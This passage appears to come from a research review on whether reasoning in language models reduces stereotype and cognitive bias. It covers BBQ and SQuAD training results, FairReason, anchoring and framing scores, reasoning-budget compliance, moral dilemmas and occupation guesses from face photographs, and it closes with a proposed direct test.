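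Training on traces gave the best results in both kinds of context, but training on answers alone achieved about four-fifths of the gain in ambiguous contexts. Training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches a model to identify when a passage lacks the answer, which is what an ambiguous BBQ question requires. The test prompt also used the same phrase for this response as the training data, "Not in background".

The traces seem to have taught the models when to answer "Not in background." Models trained only on answers became less accurate when the passage did contain the answer, probably because they gave that response too often. Models trained on traces improved whether or not the passage contained the answer. This is good evidence that learning to reason about a passage helps with BBQ, but weaker evidence about stereotypes than the paper's title suggests.

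Kabra and colleagues also claim that models with stronger reasoning are less biased to begin with. In ambiguous contexts, the distilled R1 version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54%, and Llama itself averaged 15%. But Luo and colleagues found that the distilled model and the instruction-tuned Llama scored almost the same, about 80%. Their questions listed "unknown" among the options, whereas Kabra and colleagues' basic prompt listed no options, so much of the gap in Kabra's results may come from how well each model follows an unusual format.

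Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *FairReason* that better reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias in other small models. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of reasoning problems and questions about bias. Reinforcement learning with about 20% bias questions gave the best balance, lowering stereotype scores by 10% while keeping 88% of the original reasoning accuracy. Adding more bias questions lowered bias only a little further and reduced reasoning ability more. The need for bias questions suggests that reasoning practice alone is not enough to remove stereotypes. However, some of these questions came from BBQ itself, so the models may partly have learned the test.

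### Anchors, frames and reasoning budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning protects models from six cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Another was framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Seven models answered 30 questions about management decisions, each with and without the misleading cue, by choosing a point on a scale. If the scale has n points, the bias score is:

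> s = k × (average answer with the cue − average answer without it) ÷ (n − 1)

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. If an anchor raises the average answer from 5.0 to 6.5 on an 11-point scale, and people's answers usually rise too, s is 0.15.

The reasoning models' bias scores, ignoring direction, averaged 0.031 higher than those of comparable models that did not reason (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). This isn't evidence that reasoning makes cognitive bias worse, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, because even the favorable end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010. Most of the comparison models scored around 0.25.

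Kraishan also requested three different reasoning budgets, but the models often ignored them. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens they used.

| Model | 1,024 requested | 4,096 requested | 8,192 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

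An eightfold increase in the reasoning budget lengthened Claude's reasoning by less than half and hardly affected GPT-5.1's. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens actually used, and found that bias didn't reliably decrease in any model as reasoning grew longer. The longest reasoning averaged only about 3,400 tokens, so the study can't show how much longer reasoning would affect bias.

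Models also differed from people in most of these tests. Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people (average score 0.16), while framing was clearly reversed (−0.34). Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, by 0.015 on average, though this could be chance.

These tests measure how models respond to a misleading number or choice of words, not to a person's race or sex, so they don't measure social bias. Developers also put far more effort into training models against racial stereotypes than against anchoring. If reasoning works by applying values learned in training, it could reduce stereotyping while leaving anchoring unchanged. The result is useful mainly as evidence that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model ignore irrelevant details.

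### What the tasks reward

Pan and colleagues tested predictions about income, reoffending and credit. They attribute the conflict between studies to differences in the tasks and in the kind of fairness measured. A more specific hypothesis is that reasoning helps when the task only requires recognizing that a group attribute should not count, and does harm when the task requires finding reasons for a difficult answer.

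In the word and code tests, the attribute is easy to see, and a model that notices it can simply divide the names evenly or leave race out of the function. But on an ambiguous BBQ question, a model that keeps looking for a reason to name someone may invent one. Something similar can happen in a close call about whether someone will reoffend, since a long trace can make almost any detail seem decisive.

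Several results count against this hypothesis. Sex and race should not have counted in Pan and colleagues' predictions either, yet flips became more common with reasoning. That may be because the attribute was only one detail among many, or because many of the flips were instability and not bias. The hypothesis also fails on some BBQ questions that have no answer, where distilled R1 models did much worse without their reasoning. Kabra and colleagues' models also got better at such questions after training on traces.

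Moral dilemmas are close decisions too, and reasoning seems to have made models' verdicts on them slightly more consistent across demographic details. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models ten dilemmas, each in three versions with different demographic details. With more reasoning, the number of dilemmas on which the verdict depended on those details fell in three models and rose in none. It fell from three to one in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one in GPT-5.5. Reasoning did not make the models more consistent in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave inconsistent verdicts on one of ten reworded pairs with reasoning and on none without it. These counts are tiny, and some of the details, such as a criminal record, might reasonably affect a moral judgment.

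In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five small models to guess people's occupations from photographs of their faces, which usually don't reveal them. Asking for reasons reduced the number of "criminal" guesses from eight to five but left the overall pattern of stereotypes in place. The models made up justifications, and one linked a turban to criminal gangs. The study is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning on bias, because the required format put the occupation before the explanation, so the written reasons could not have influenced the guess.

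Models differ widely on the same task, which is the biggest difficulty for the hypothesis. Thinking roughly halved the size of Claude's word associations but left Gemini's almost unchanged. In the code test, the bias rate fell from 0.71 to 0.59 in Qwen3-14B and rose from 0.60 to 0.64 in Qwen3-8B. Task type can therefore be only part of the explanation, and a model's training may matter more.

A direct test would use one model and one set of records for both kinds of task. Researchers could ask the model to write a function that predicts income, then ask it to judge each person individually, with a placebo edit to measure instability. They would run both tasks with reasoning on and off. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should remove sex from the function but raise the excess flip rate in the individual judgments.
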